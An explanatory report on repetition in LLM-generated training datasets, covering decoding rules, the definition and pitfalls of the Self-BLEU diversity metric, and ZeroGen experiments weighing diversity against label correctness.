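# Why LLM-generated training examples repeat themselves, and how Self-BLEU measures it

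## How a language model is asked to write a labelled dataset

A labelled dataset is a collection of texts, each labelled with its class, such as film reviews marked positive or negative, or news stories marked by topic. Programs that sort text learn from such collections. People can write and label the texts, but a large language model can too, and the texts it produces are called synthetic training data. The model that writes the examples is the generator (some papers say "teacher"), and a smaller model, the student model, learns the task from those examples. For comparison, researchers use the human dataset, which consists of human-written examples for the same task and which papers also call "gold" or "oracle" data.

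Generated datasets tend to be repetitive. For example, a language model asked a thousand times for a positive film review often reuses the same openings, stock phrases and sentence structures.

People put up with this partly because generating text is fast and cheap. In *ZeroGen*, Ye, Gao and colleagues (2022) generated 200,000 examples for a task in about 12 hours on a single graphics processor. In *Dynamic Context Evolution for Scalable Synthetic Data Generation*, Lingo and Chhajer (2026) paid roughly $0.50 per 1,000 candidate texts through ordinary commercial access to a model. Human-labelled examples can also be scarce. One ZeroGen task, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, had only 2,500 of them for training.

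For some tasks, the human data exists but nobody can publish it. Kim, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Privasis*, wanted to train small models to remove private details from documents, so they needed many documents containing such details. They generated 1.4 million, including medical histories, legal papers and text messages, all about invented people. A student model trained on this data, with 4 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), removed everything it was supposed to in 72.5% of standard test cases, more than any other model they tested, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5. On a harder test set, it scored 12.4%, slightly below GPT-5's 13.1%. A model of that size can run on a user's own device, so the private text never has to leave it.

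### Label first, text second

Human annotators usually start from a text and decide on its label. Generation runs the other way. For film reviews, the ZeroGen procedure goes like this:

1. Draw a label at random, with every class equally likely.
2. Put the label into a template. For the positive class, one template reads: The movie review in positive sentiment is: followed by an opening quotation mark.
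3. Let the generator continue from there until it closes the quotation.
4. Throw the text away if it is very short, very long or lacks the closing mark. Otherwise store it together with the label from step 1.
5. Repeat until there are enough pairs (200,000 in the main experiments), then train the student on them.

A prompt that names a class and asks for an example of it, like the one in step 2, is called a label-conditioned prompt. The largest generator in the main experiments was GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, which the procedure leaves unchanged. The students were far smaller. DistilBERT has 66 million parameters, and the other student, an older type of network, has about 7 million. Ye and colleagues assumed that no human labels were available, so they held back a tenth of the synthetic texts to choose between versions of the student. On IMDb, a standard set of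 film reviews, DistilBERT reached 84.3% accuracy when trained on synthetic texts and 87.2% when trained on 25,000 human reviews.

Each label records the class named in the request, but the generator may have written text that doesn't belong to that class. The dataset's label correctness is the share of examples that do belong to the requested class, and steps 1 to 5 do not check it.

The prompt also varies little. With the template above and two classes, there are exactly two prompts, and each has to yield 100,000 different reviews. Ye and colleagues could not get 100,000 distinct texts from either a bare "Positive Movie Review:" or a sentence beginning "It was a review for a great movie", so they trained the students for those templates on 10,000. They also tried a template that includes a film title, which makes the prompt itself vary. Prompts vary more in tasks that involve a pair of texts.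 To get a question about a passage, for example, they took the passage from an existing collection and had the generator write only the question, so the prompt changed with every passage.

GPT-2 could only continue a text, but newer generators follow instructions, and their prompts are longer. In *Synthetic Data Characterization via Training Dynamics*, Lago, Ezquerro and Vilares (2026) used six open models of 4 to 27 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama, Olmo and Qwen families. In their simplest prompt for film reviews, they list five classes from very negative to very positive, ask for 20 reviews of one class, and specify a typical length and the file format. They end by telling the model to produce only novel and distinct samples and to avoid generic phrasing and repetitive patterns.

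Even with this instruction, Lago and colleagues found many near-duplicates, both among the generated texts and between those texts and the human dataset. They measured the overlap between two texts by dividing the number of pieces the texts shared by the number of pieces found in either, then filtered so that no two remaining texts overlapped by more than about 0.4. To match the size of the human dataset after filtering, they often had to generate 3 to 25 times as many examples. That range includes two grammar-tagging tasks, for which they had to lower the randomness to get well-formed output, so it probably overstates how many extra examples the film reviews alone required.

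### How the generator picks each word

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the prompt and everything written so far. The probability of a whole text is the product of the steps:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}P(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

A separate decoding rule chooses the next token from these probabilities. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) compares the common decoding rules.

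- Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token. It involves no chance, so under a fixed prompt it gives the same text every time.
- Temperature reshapes the probabilities before a random draw. If $u$ is the model's raw score for a token, its probability becomes proportional to $\exp(u/t)$. A temperature $t$ below 1 shifts probability towards the favourites, and one above 1 spreads it out.
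- Top-k sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, rescales their probabilities so that they add up to 1, and draws from those.
- Nucleus sampling, also known as top-p, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least $p$, then rescales and draws. The set grows where many continuations are plausible and shrinks where few are.

Suppose a generator with a vocabulary of only five tokens is about to write the first word of a positive film review. The numbers in this example are invented.

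| First token | Model's own probability | Greedy | Temperature 0.5 | Top-k, k = 2 | Nucleus, p = 0.8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| This | 0.42 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| A | 0.28 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| I | 0.14 | 0 | 0.07 | 0 | 0.17 |
| From | 0.11 | 0 | 0.04 | 0 | 0 |
| Few | 0.05 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Chance that two reviews open alike | 0.29 | 1 | 0.45 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

The last row is the sum of the squares of the column above it, which gives the chance that two separate reviews start with the same word. Even when the generator draws from its unadjusted probabilities, that chance is 29%, and every rule in the table increases it. A higher temperature reduces it, but only to about 23% at a temperature of 2, and with five tokens it can never fall below 20%.

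Sampling without truncation can make text incoherent, because a real vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens that are each very unlikely at a given point but together have a sizeable probability. Holtzman and colleagues found that GPT-2 Large became incoherent for this reason when it sampled from the full vocabulary. People who generate data therefore usually exclude the least likely tokens. For film reviews, Lago and colleagues combined all three adjustments, with temperatures between 0.8 and 1.2, a top-p of 0.95 and a top-k of 50. The measurements on the ZeroGen datasets later in this report give a better idea than a toy table of how such settings affect repetition and label correctness.

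Some recent commercial models no longer offer these controls. When Lingo and Chhajer ran their experiments, OpenAI's interface for gpt-5-mini had no setting for temperature or top-p. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet ignores temperature, top-p and top-k, according to the *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* from OpenRouter, a service through which customers can use the model. Anyone who wants more varied text from models like these has to change the prompt or filter the output.

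### Repetition across texts, and the word "collapse"

The repetition discussed here is between texts that share a label. A hundred positive reviews might all begin "This film is a", praise a "stunning performance" and close by recommending the film to everyone. Researchers usually count such overlap in n-grams, which are runs of *n* consecutive words or tokens. For example, "a stunning performance" is a 3-gram. Most papers use Self-BLEU, a score based on how many n-grams each text shares with the other texts in its set.

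A single text can also get stuck in a loop, which is a different fault. Holtzman and colleagues gave GPT-2 Large the start of a news story about unicorns in the Andes and used beam search, a method that tracks several candidate continuations at once to find a highly probable one. The continuation soon became the name of a Mexican university repeated over and over. They traced such loops to a feedback effect in which the model assigns a higher probability to a phrase each time it occurs.

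That feedback requires the earlier copy to be in the model's context. When a model writes a dataset, the earlier copy generally isn't there, because, as Lingo and Chhajer point out, every new request starts from a blank context. The model therefore cannot imitate review 12 when it writes review 900. The two resemble each other because both came from the same probabilities under the same prompt, and each may read well on its own. If a prompt asks for 20 reviews at once, the model can take account of the earlier reviews in that batch, but the next batch starts from a blank context again.

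Some repetition is therefore normal. If 42% of human reviewers began with "This", a generator that did so at the same rate would be working correctly. Within-label diversity, which is how much the examples of one class differ from each other, means little on its own, so it helps to compare it with the diversity of the human dataset.

Papers on this subject often use the word "collapse", which has at least three different meanings. The oldest is mode collapse, which comes from work on generative adversarial networks, image generators that learn by trying to fool a second network. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (2017) defines it as a generator turning several different random inputs into the same output. Complete mode collapse is rare in practice, but partial mode collapse is common. For example, a generator might produce many images with the same colours, or of the same dog from different angles. Applied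 to language models, the term describes a model that tends to produce a small family of very similar outputs.

Repetition within one generation run, the subject here, is a property of the dataset. Lingo and Chhajer call their version of it "cross-batch mode collapse". The name is slightly unfortunate because it suggests that the generator must be the cause. A generator with mode collapse will write repetitive datasets, but so will one with sensible probabilities if the prompt is too narrow or the temperature too low, as the toy table suggests.

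Model collapse is a different problem. It drew press attention largely through Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. It occurs in a chain of models, where the first trains on real data and generates samples, the second trains on those samples and generates its own, and so on, with quality getting worse along the way. *Context Collapse* (2026) similarly defines it as the result of repeated training on the output of earlier versions of the same model. A ZeroGen-style run has no such chain. The generator doesn't change, the student trains only once, and the examples are already repetitive before that training starts.

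The literature does not always distinguish these. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 28 papers on model collapse and found eight definitions. In one of them, later models lose whole clusters of the real data or blur them together, which some researchers also call "mode collapse". When a paper reports collapse, it helps to check whether the researchers retrained a model on its own output or just asked the same model the same thing many times.

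## How Self-BLEU is computed, from the 2018 Texygen benchmark

Self-BLEU dates from 2018, before people used large language models to write training data. Several research groups were then building text generators as generative adversarial networks (GANs), and these often suffered from mode collapse, as image GANs did.

Researchers usually measured the quality of generated sentences with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for how many of a text's n-grams also occur in one or more reference texts. They used real sentences as the references, so the score did not detect repetition. Budhkar, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2019), in *Generative Adversarial Networks for text using word2vec intermediaries*, point out that a generator can get a perfect score by writing the same real sentence every time.

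In *Texygen*, Zhu, Lu and colleagues (2018) presented a public platform for testing text generators and wrote that they knew of no good measure of diversity. To measure it, they calculated a BLEU score for each generated sentence, using the other generated sentences as references, so a high score now meant repetition. They called the average of these scores Self-BLEU.

### BLEU step by step

Kishore Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU in 2002 to score machine translations. A sentence usually has several good translations, so they allowed several human reference translations for each sentence.

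The first step is to compute the n-gram precision, $p_n$, for each n-gram length $n$. This is the fraction of the text's n-grams that also occur in a reference.

The count has a cap, because otherwise a text consisting of "the" seven times would have a perfect 1-gram precision against any reference containing "the". BLEU credits an n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the single reference that has it most often. Lee, Li and colleagues, in *BLEU Score*, the BLEU code of a popular Python library called NLTK, work through this case. One of their references is "the cat is on the mat", which has two occurrences of "the", and the other has one, so the precision is 2/7. As a formula, with $g$ running over the distinct n-grams of the text and $r$ over the references:

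$$p_n=\frac{\sum_{g}\min\big(\text{count of } g \text{ in the text},\ \max_{r}\,\text{count of } g \text{ in } r\big)}{\text{number of n-grams in the text}}$$

The second step combines the precisions for different lengths into their geometric mean. BLEU-4 gives equal weight to lengths 1 to 4, so it includes single words as well as 4-grams. Because the precisions are multiplied, a low value at one length lowers the whole score, and a single zero makes the score zero.

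The third step is the brevity penalty, BP, which lowers the score of texts that are too short. Without it, the two-word "translation" "of the" would get full marks against any reference containing that phrase. If the text has $c$ words and the reference closest to it in length has $r$ words, then

$$\text{BLEU-4}=BP\cdot(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^{1/4},\qquad BP=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } c\ge r\\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c<r\end{cases}$$

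Against a 16-word reference, the penalty for "of the" is $e^{-7}$, or about 0.0009.

BLEU checks whether n-grams in the generated text appear in the references, but not the reverse. Leaving out n-grams that are common in the references doesn't lower the score, except indirectly through the brevity penalty. A generator can therefore lose most of the variety of real text and still get a high BLEU score.

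### Self-BLEU on three film reviews

For a set $S$ of $N$ texts $s_1,\dots,s_N$, Self-BLEU is the average BLEU of each text, with all the other texts in the set as its references:

$$\text{Self-BLEU}(S)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\text{BLEU}\big(s_i,\ S\setminus\{s_i\}\big)$$

Here are three invented reviews of the kind a generator might write under one label-conditioned prompt:

1. this movie was a delight from start to finish
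2. this movie was a joy from start to finish
3. the film was a delight from start to finish

Each has nine words, so it contains nine 1-grams, eight 2-grams, seven 3-grams and six 4-grams. The lengths are equal, so the brevity penalty is 1 throughout. The table shows the share of each review's n-grams that occur in at least one of the other two. (No n-gram occurs twice within a review, so the cap has no effect.)

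| Review | 1-grams | 2-grams | 3-grams | 4-grams | BLEU-4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 9/9 | 8/8 | 7/7 | 5/6 | 0.955 |
| 2 | 8/9 | 6/8 | 4/7 | 2/6 | 0.597 |
| 3 | 7/9 | 6/8 | 5/7 | 4/6 | 0.726 |

For review 2, the word "joy" occurs nowhere else. That costs it one 1-gram, but also two 2-grams, three 3-grams and four 4-grams, because every n-gram that includes "joy" fails to match. Its score is

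$$\left(\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6}\right)^{1/4}=0.127^{1/4}\approx 0.597$$

Review 3 scores higher than review 2 even though it has two unmatched words, "the" and "film", because those words are at the start, where fewer n-grams include them. Changing a word in the middle of a sentence lowers BLEU more than changing one at the start or end.

Review 1 has only one unmatched n-gram, "movie was a delight". The average of the three scores is 0.759, so Self-BLEU-4 is about 0.76.

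Pairwise Self-BLEU, a variant, compares the texts two at a time and averages the scores. Reviews 1 and 2 score 0.597, reviews 1 and 3 score 0.726, and reviews 2 and 3 score 0.355. The average is 0.56, while standard Self-BLEU gives 0.76 for the same texts.

Review 1 accounts for the largest part of the difference. Review 2 contains its first four words and review 3 its last seven, so together they contain almost every piece of it. Neither does so alone, so its pairwise average is only 0.66. Reviews 2 and 3 each get all of their matches from review 1, and the other review adds none. That extra reference doesn't lower their Self-BLEU scores, but it brings down their pairwise averages because its low score is included.

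A set of texts that combine the same stock phrases in different ways can have a Self-BLEU close to 1, even if no two texts are near-copies. This makes the score fairly well suited to studying generated datasets, since much of the complaint about them concerns stock phrases, but it can't be used to distinguish recombined phrases from outright duplicates.

### What Texygen measured

Zhu and colleagues took 20,000 captions from COCO, a collection of photographs with descriptions written by people. They trained each generator on half of the captions and kept the other half for testing. One generator was an ordinary language model trained by maximum likelihood estimation (MLE), which adjusts the model to make the real next word as probable as possible. The others were GANs. The researchers left out one GAN because it failed to produce meaningful sentences. The table lists the models by Self-BLEU-4,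 from least to most repetitive.

| Model | BLEU-4 against training captions | BLEU-4 against test captions | Self-BLEU-2 | Self-BLEU-4 | Self-BLEU-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MLE | 0.570 | 0.305 | 0.916 | 0.583 | 0.408 |
| MaliGAN | 0.482 | 0.257 | 0.918 | 0.606 | 0.437 |
| SeqGAN | 0.530 | 0.294 | 0.950 | 0.670 | 0.489 |
| RankGAN | 0.601 | 0.264 | 0.959 | 0.762 | 0.618 |
| TextGAN | 0.596 | 0.277 | 0.942 | 0.804 | 0.746 |
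| LeakGAN | 0.660 | 0.355 | 0.966 | 0.848 | 0.780 |

LeakGAN had the highest BLEU against real captions, both training and test, so choosing a generator by BLEU alone would have meant choosing the most repetitive one. Ranking the five GANs by BLEU against the training captions gives almost the same order as ranking them by Self-BLEU-4; only RankGAN and TextGAN swap places.

The sample outputs make TextGAN's number easy to believe. *Evaluation*, a page of Texygen's documentation, lists six captions from each model. Two of TextGAN's six are "a motorcycle ." and the other four mention a bathroom. Despite this repetition, TextGAN had a higher BLEU-4 against the training captions than the MLE model.

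A low Self-BLEU doesn't guarantee good text either. One of the MLE captions on the same page reads "there are tiled hanging across a large the toilet". As *Jointly Measuring Diversity and Quality* (2019) points out, Self-BLEU doesn't measure quality, so it needs to be paired with a score that does.

Zhu and colleagues also write that all the models are clearly less diverse than the original training data. They may be right, but neither their table nor the one in the documentation has a row for the training data. This is a serious gap because captions of everyday photographs have a lot in common even when people write them, and phrases like "a man riding a" must occur in many of the real ones. The human score could be 0.55, in which case the MLE model was nearly as varied as people, or it could be 0.3. Without that score, the table shows how the generators compare with each other, but not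 how repetitive they are by human standards.

### Choices that change the number

The formula leaves several things open, and some of them move the score by more than the differences that researchers want to measure.

**N-gram length.** The three reviews have a Self-BLEU-2 of 0.86, a Self-BLEU-3 of 0.82 and a Self-BLEU-4 of 0.76. Longer n-grams are harder to match, so the score falls as n increases. They also separate generators better. In the Texygen table, all six models are within 0.05 of each other on Self-BLEU-2, but they range from 0.408 to 0.780 on Self-BLEU-5. The ranking can also change with n. TextGAN is less repetitive than SeqGAN on Self-BLEU-2 but much more repetitive on Self-BLEU-4. A Self-BLEU score is therefore very hard to interpret without its n.

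**Smoothing.** No 5-gram of review 2 occurs in the other reviews, so its BLEU-5 is 0, however many shorter n-grams match. Smoothing methods replace such zeros with small positive values. Lee and colleagues provide several. Their method 1, the one Texygen uses, puts 0.1 in place of a match count of 0. Method 2 adds 1 to both the number of matches and the number of n-grams for every length above 1, whether or not there was a zero. These are the results for the three reviews:

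| Smoothing | BLEU-5 of review 2 | Self-BLEU-5 of the set |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 | 0.52 |
| Method 1 | 0.30 | 0.62 |
| Method 2 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Identical texts can score below 1 on BLEU-4 if they have fewer than four tokens. For example, "a motorcycle ." has three tokens and therefore no 4-grams, which NLTK's code treats as zero matches out of one. If a generator produces that caption a thousand times, each copy has a BLEU-4 of 0 without smoothing and 0.56 with method 1.

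**Number of texts.** A larger set gives each text more references, and each new reference is another chance to match. The reviews show how large the effect can be. Self-BLEU on a set of only two texts is the same as their pairwise score, so the pairwise average of 0.56 is also the Self-BLEU to expect from two of the three reviews picked at random. With all three, it is 0.76. The generator has not changed, only the sample size. (The brevity penalty can occasionally push the other way, when a new reference is closer in length to the text but longer than it.)

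Self-BLEU tends to rise with the number of reference sentences, so comparing scores between papers is risky. Budhkar and colleagues could not tell from the Texygen paper how many sentences its Self-BLEU scores were based on. For their own GAN, they generated 1,000 sentences and compared each with the other 999. They compare a Self-BLEU-2 of 0.762 for captions of up to 20 words with 0.916 for Texygen's MLE model, and conclude that their generator is more diverse. If Texygen used many more than 1,000 sentences, some of that gap comes from the number of references.

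Comparing every text with every other takes $N(N-1)$ comparisons, which is about a million for 1,000 texts and about 40 billion for the 200,000 texts of a ZeroGen dataset. NLTK's code adds to the work by recounting the n-grams of every reference for each text it scores. Researchers therefore often compute Self-BLEU on a sample. Scoring 1,000 random texts against the whole dataset estimates the full dataset's Self-BLEU, but comparing those 1,000 only with each other usually gives a lower score.

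The computation doesn't have to take quadratic time, because the cap in BLEU depends only on the highest count of an n-gram in any other text. A program can go through the dataset once and store the highest and second-highest count of each n-gram. When the text being scored has the highest count, the program uses the second-highest instead. The running time then grows roughly in proportion to the amount of text, although the table of counts can take a lot of memory.

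The brevity penalty rarely matters in a large set, because most texts will have a reference of about the same length. It matters much more in pairwise Self-BLEU, where each text has only one reference. When a 12-word text is scored against a 28-word text, the penalty multiplies its score by 0.26, but the longer text gets no penalty when scored against the shorter one. Some researchers leave the penalty out.

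Self-BLEU also depends on how the text is tokenised. Suppose each of the three reviews ended in a full stop. If the program splits text only at spaces, "finish." is a single token and Self-BLEU-4 stays at 0.76. If it treats the full stop as a separate token, every review gains a match at every n-gram length and the score rises to 0.79. Budhkar and colleagues trained one version of their GAN on captions split at spaces and another on captions split by NLTK's tokeniser, and got Self-BLEU-2 scores of 0.709 and 0.762. Because these are two different trained models, the gap isn't purely an effect of how tokens are counted, but it is in the expected direction.

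Language models have their own tokenisers, which break rare words into pieces. *Intent Factored Generation* (2025) uses the Qwen2.5-7B tokeniser for Self-BLEU because, at high temperatures, the outputs often contained non-word strings with no spaces between them. When words are split this way, a single shared rare word can count as a matching 3-gram.

Self-BLEU averages the scores of the individual texts. Papineni and colleagues' BLEU for a whole collection instead adds up all the matches and then divides once. In an NLTK example with two sentences, the two methods give 0.622 and 0.592, respectively. For the three reviews, the difference is smaller, 0.76 against 0.77.

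### One name for several measures

Papers also use the name Self-BLEU for calculations that compare different things. This may be partly because Zhu and colleagues call the whole collection of generated sentences a "document" in the original definition. *Story Generation from Visual Inputs* (2024), a survey, gives the same formula as above but applies it to the sentences within one text. The result measures whether one story repeats itself, rather than whether different stories resemble each other.

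*Intent Factored Generation* also compares each text with all the others, but within a group of responses to a single prompt. Its plots show 1 minus Self-BLEU, so higher values mean more diverse responses. On that scale, the three reviews score 0.24.

*Toward Diverse Precondition Generation* (Kwon, Chambers and Balasubramanian, 2021) uses the pairwise version. Its generators take an event from a news story and write ten things that must have happened first. Beam search, a decoding method that looks for highly probable text, produced very repetitive outputs. For one event, the top four were all about the Senate voting, and differed only in the day of the week and in whether the vote was overwhelming. Yet the Self-BLEU for beam search was just 0.234, which is lower than any score in the Texygen table and would suggest excellent diversity to a reader used to Texygen's scores. It was high only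 compared with the paper's other systems, which scored between 0.013 and 0.038.

*ReviewAgents* (2025), a paper on generating reviews of scientific papers, defines Self-BLEU by comparing each text with one other variant. It reports an "Inverse Self-BLEU", where higher again means more diverse. *Visual Information Guided Zero-Shot Paraphrase Generation* (Lin and Wan, 2022) defines Self-BLEU as the BLEU between a paraphrase and its source sentence, which measures how much the model changed its input. A model that rewrote every sentence thoroughly but always in the same style could get a good score.

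Applied to the three reviews, these definitions give the following BLEU-4 results:

| References for each review | Score |
| --- | --- |
| Both other reviews together | 0.76 |
| The other reviews one at a time, averaged | 0.56 |
| One other review | 0.44 to 0.68, depending on which one |
| Review 1 as the source, with 2 and 3 as its paraphrases | 0.66 |

Inconsistent scales are a smaller problem. In the same paper, Budhkar and colleagues report Self-BLEU-2 as a percentage for generated Chinese poems (66.08%) and as a decimal for captions (0.762).

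### The fault in the official code

Even researchers who used the original definition may not have computed it correctly, because of how the official Self-BLEU code handled references. Researchers typically run such code many times during training to follow a model's progress. In *Self-Adversarial Learning with Comparative Discrimination for Text Generation*, Zhou, Ge and colleagues (2020) found that the code loaded the references only on the first run, so every later run compared the model's new sentences with those from the first.

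The resulting score measures how much a generator's current output overlaps with its earlier output. A generator that came to repeat a single sentence unlike any it wrote at the start would get a low score and look diverse.

Zhou and colleagues changed the code so that sentences and references always came from the same set. Self-BLEU-2 to Self-BLEU-5 were then exactly 1 for every model. They do not explain this, but the code probably did not remove each sentence from its own references, so every sentence matched itself completely. The models are unlikely to have collapsed into repeating the same text, because their sample sentences in the paper clearly differ from each other.

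It isn't clear how this affects the scores in the Texygen table. None of them is 1, so they probably came either from later runs that used outdated references or from a part of the code that did leave out the sentence being scored.

Zhou and colleagues replaced Self-BLEU with backward BLEU, which scores real test sentences using generated sentences as the references. Unlike with Self-BLEU, a higher score means more diversity, because the generated set contains more of the n-grams that people use. They trained each model five times on COCO captions. The MLE model, an ordinary language model, had a backward BLEU-4 of 0.332, against 0.285 for SeqGAN, 0.279 for MaliGAN and 0.277 for RankGAN. Backward BLEU doesn't depend on the faulty code, and it supports one result from Texygen, that the MLE model was more varied than these three GANs.

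LeakGAN was the most repetitive model in the Texygen table by a clear margin, but its backward BLEU-4 was 0.321, which is within the variation between runs of the MLE score. Both results could be correct. Zhu and colleagues mention that LeakGAN tends to write longer sentences, and a set of long sentences can repeat itself heavily and still contain most of the n-grams in the human captions. The outdated references could also have inflated LeakGAN's Self-BLEU, or the two groups' training runs may have produced different results.

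## How sampling rules changed repetition and label errors in ZeroGen

The Texygen table has no score for human text. Ye and colleagues included one in 2022 when they used Self-BLEU to study their ZeroGen datasets, an early use of the score on generated training data. They generated the data with GPT-2 XL, which had no preference training (tuning a model towards answers that people rate highly). Its repetition must therefore come from the prompt, the model's own probabilities and the decoding rule, and the experiment varied only the decoding rule.

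It covered three tasks. One was the IMDb film reviews. In SQuAD, a question-answering task, the generator gets a passage and an answer and writes a matching question. In QNLI, an inference task, it gets a short text and writes a question that the text either does or doesn't answer. For each task and decoding rule, Ye and colleagues generated 100,000 examples and measured:

- Self-BLEU-4 on 1,000 randomly chosen texts, each scored against the other 999
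- label correctness, according to RoBERTa-Large, a classifier that they had trained on the human dataset
- the accuracy of two students on human-written test examples. One was DistilBERT and the other was the older type of network, an LSTM.

### Film reviews

| Decoding rule | Self-BLEU-4 | Label correctness | DistilBERT accuracy | LSTM accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human dataset | 0.30 | 92.4% | 87.2% | 84.6% |
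| Greedy | 0.92 | 99.7% | 74.4% | 54.7% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 0.59 | 94.5% | 79.5% | 57.3% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.25 | 84.9% | 83.7% | 72.2% |
| Top-k, k = 80 | 0.20 | 84.1% | 83.7% | 71.1% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.15 | 82.5% | 83.4% | 71.8% |

With greedy decoding, two fixed prompts would have produced only two different reviews and a Self-BLEU of 1. The score was 0.92, which suggests that Ye and colleagues used the template that includes a film title. Even with titles in the prompts, the reviews shared most of their phrases.

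Looser sampling greatly reduced repetition. Nucleus sampling cut Self-BLEU to about a sixth of the greedy score, but the share of labels the classifier marked wrong rose from 0.3% to more than 17%. Loosening sampling improved both student models up to top-k 40. Loosening it further lowered Self-BLEU from 0.25 to 0.15 but did not improve the students.

Repetition hurt the LSTM much more than DistilBERT. Trained on the greedy reviews, the LSTM reached 54.7% accuracy and DistilBERT reached 74.4%, when guessing would give 50%. DistilBERT probably did better because it had already learned from a large amount of ordinary text, while the LSTM started from random values and had to learn every word from the synthetic data.

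Looser sampling can produce wrong labels because the label appears only in the prompt and affects the text only by making some words more probable than others. After "The movie review in positive sentiment is:", a word like "dull" is unlikely but possible, and a looser rule leaves more such words available to pick. The risk grows with the length of the text. If a rule picks a word of the wrong sentiment 0.1% of the time, a 20-word review has about a 2% chance of containing at least one. At a rate of 1%, the chance is about 18%. One such word may not reverse the review's sentiment, but the model continues from what it has already written, and "The plot is dull" is more likely to be followed by another complaint than by praise.

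### How reliable is the label check?

The classifier agreed with 99.7% of the greedy labels but only 92.4% of the human ones, probably because the greedy reviews were easier to classify, not because GPT-2 XL labelled reviews better than people did. Human reviews contain irony and mixed verdicts, which a classifier can misread, while the greedy reviews were probably blunt. Some of the apparent label errors under looser sampling may also be correctly labelled reviews that are harder to classify.

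Ye and colleagues also asked four experts to check a sample of 100 reviews per rule. A review counted as correct if it was on topic and its label was right. The experts rated how natural each review sounded as well.

| Decoding rule | Correct, classifier | Correct, experts | Naturalness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human dataset | 92% | 92% | 4.46 |
| Greedy | 100% | 91% | 3.55 |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 85% | 72% | 3.75 |
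| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 83% | 81% | 3.89 |

Like the classifier, the experts found greedy decoding correct more often than either sampling rule, but they did not rate it above human text as the classifier had. They put nucleus sampling nine points ahead of top-k 40, whereas the classifier had put it slightly behind. With 100 reviews per rule, a nine-point gap is only about one and a half standard errors, so it could easily be chance. I would not use these numbers to choose between the two sampling rules.

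### Questions and inference

On these tasks, the sampling rule that produced the most diverse examples did not produce the best student model. The accuracy figures below are for DistilBERT. For SQuAD, they are the share of answers that exactly matched a reference answer.

| Decoding rule | SQuAD Self-BLEU-4 | SQuAD correctness | SQuAD student | QNLI Self-BLEU-4 | QNLI correctness | QNLI student |
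| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human dataset | 0.14 | 95.4% | 76.3% | 0.14 | 93.0% | 88.1% |
| Greedy | 0.55 | 31.1% | 24.2% | 0.54 | 83.2% | 63.6% |
| Top-k, k = 5 | 0.29 | 18.7% | 25.7% | 0.28 | 74.0% | 71.8% |
| Top-k, k = 40 | 0.17 | 14.6% | 24.7% | 0.14 | 64.3% | 70.4% |
| Top-k, k = 80 | 0.17 | 13.7% | 24.1% | 0.12 | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Nucleus, p = 0.9 | 0.16 | 13.3% | 23.9% | 0.11 | 63.4% | 70.6% |

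Data sampled with top-k 5 produced the best student on both SQuAD and QNLI, although its Self-BLEU was twice that of the human-written data. The student trained on nucleus-sampled data scored 1.8 points lower on SQuAD and 1.3 points lower on QNLI. These gaps are small, but the LSTM also did best with top-k 5 on both tasks, and on SQuAD it scored 13.2% with top-k 5 and 8.8% with nucleus sampling.

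SQuAD questions repeated less than film reviews even before the sampling rules changed, because each passage makes a new prompt. With greedy decoding, their Self-BLEU was about 0.55, compared with 0.92 for the reviews. The questions could also be wrong in more ways. Ye and colleagues point out that a SQuAD question has to fit both the passage and the answer, while a film review only has to match its label.

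Subtracting the share of wrong labels from the share of right ones gives a margin that shows how much the errors matter. In a task with two classes, this margin is zero if the labels are random. Going from top-k 5 to nucleus sampling reduced it from 89 to 65 points for film reviews and from 48 to 27 points for QNLI, which lost almost half of an already small margin. In both tasks, looser sampling increased diversity but also produced more wrong labels, and on QNLI the added errors outweighed the gain in diversity.

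### Why a score below the human one is no proof of better data

A lower Self-BLEU does not always mean better training data. Three of the sampling rules produced film reviews with a Self-BLEU below the human dataset's 0.30, but models trained on them performed worse than models trained on the human reviews. DistilBERT was at least 3.5 points behind, despite training on four times as many reviews, and the LSTM was more than 12 points behind.

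Wrong labels explain some of this, but incoherent text also lowers Self-BLEU, because nonsense rarely repeats the same 4-grams. Holtzman and colleagues, whose use of Self-BLEU the ZeroGen experiment follows, therefore treated the score closest to that of human text as the best. Their human web text scored 0.31, and nucleus sampling with p = 0.95 scored 0.32. Sampling from the full vocabulary produced incoherent text, and its score of 0.28 made that text look more diverse than human writing.

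Length probably affects the scores too. IMDb reviews often run to a couple of hundred words, while the generated reviews printed in the ZeroGen paper are a sentence or two long. A thousand long reviews contain many more n-grams for each text to match, which raises the Self-BLEU score of the human reviews. Part of the gap between 0.30 and 0.15 may therefore come from length rather than from how varied the writing is.

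Raising the temperature may also make generated text more varied without making it cover more of what people write. *Improving Diversity in Language Models* (2025) separates precision, roughly how much of the generated text resembles human text, from recall, how much of the range of human text the model covers. Lowering the temperature reduced recall. But on story writing and programming tasks, raising it hardly improved recall and eventually made it worse.

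So the human score is a reference point, and there is no reason to try to beat it. *A Single Example Can Improve Zero-Shot Data Generation* (2021) had already used human data this way, marking the human level on a plot of diversity against label accuracy, though it measured diversity differently. A Self-BLEU far above the human score suggests that the generated texts lack much of the variety in human writing. If the score is far below the human one, it's worth reading some of the texts to find out why.

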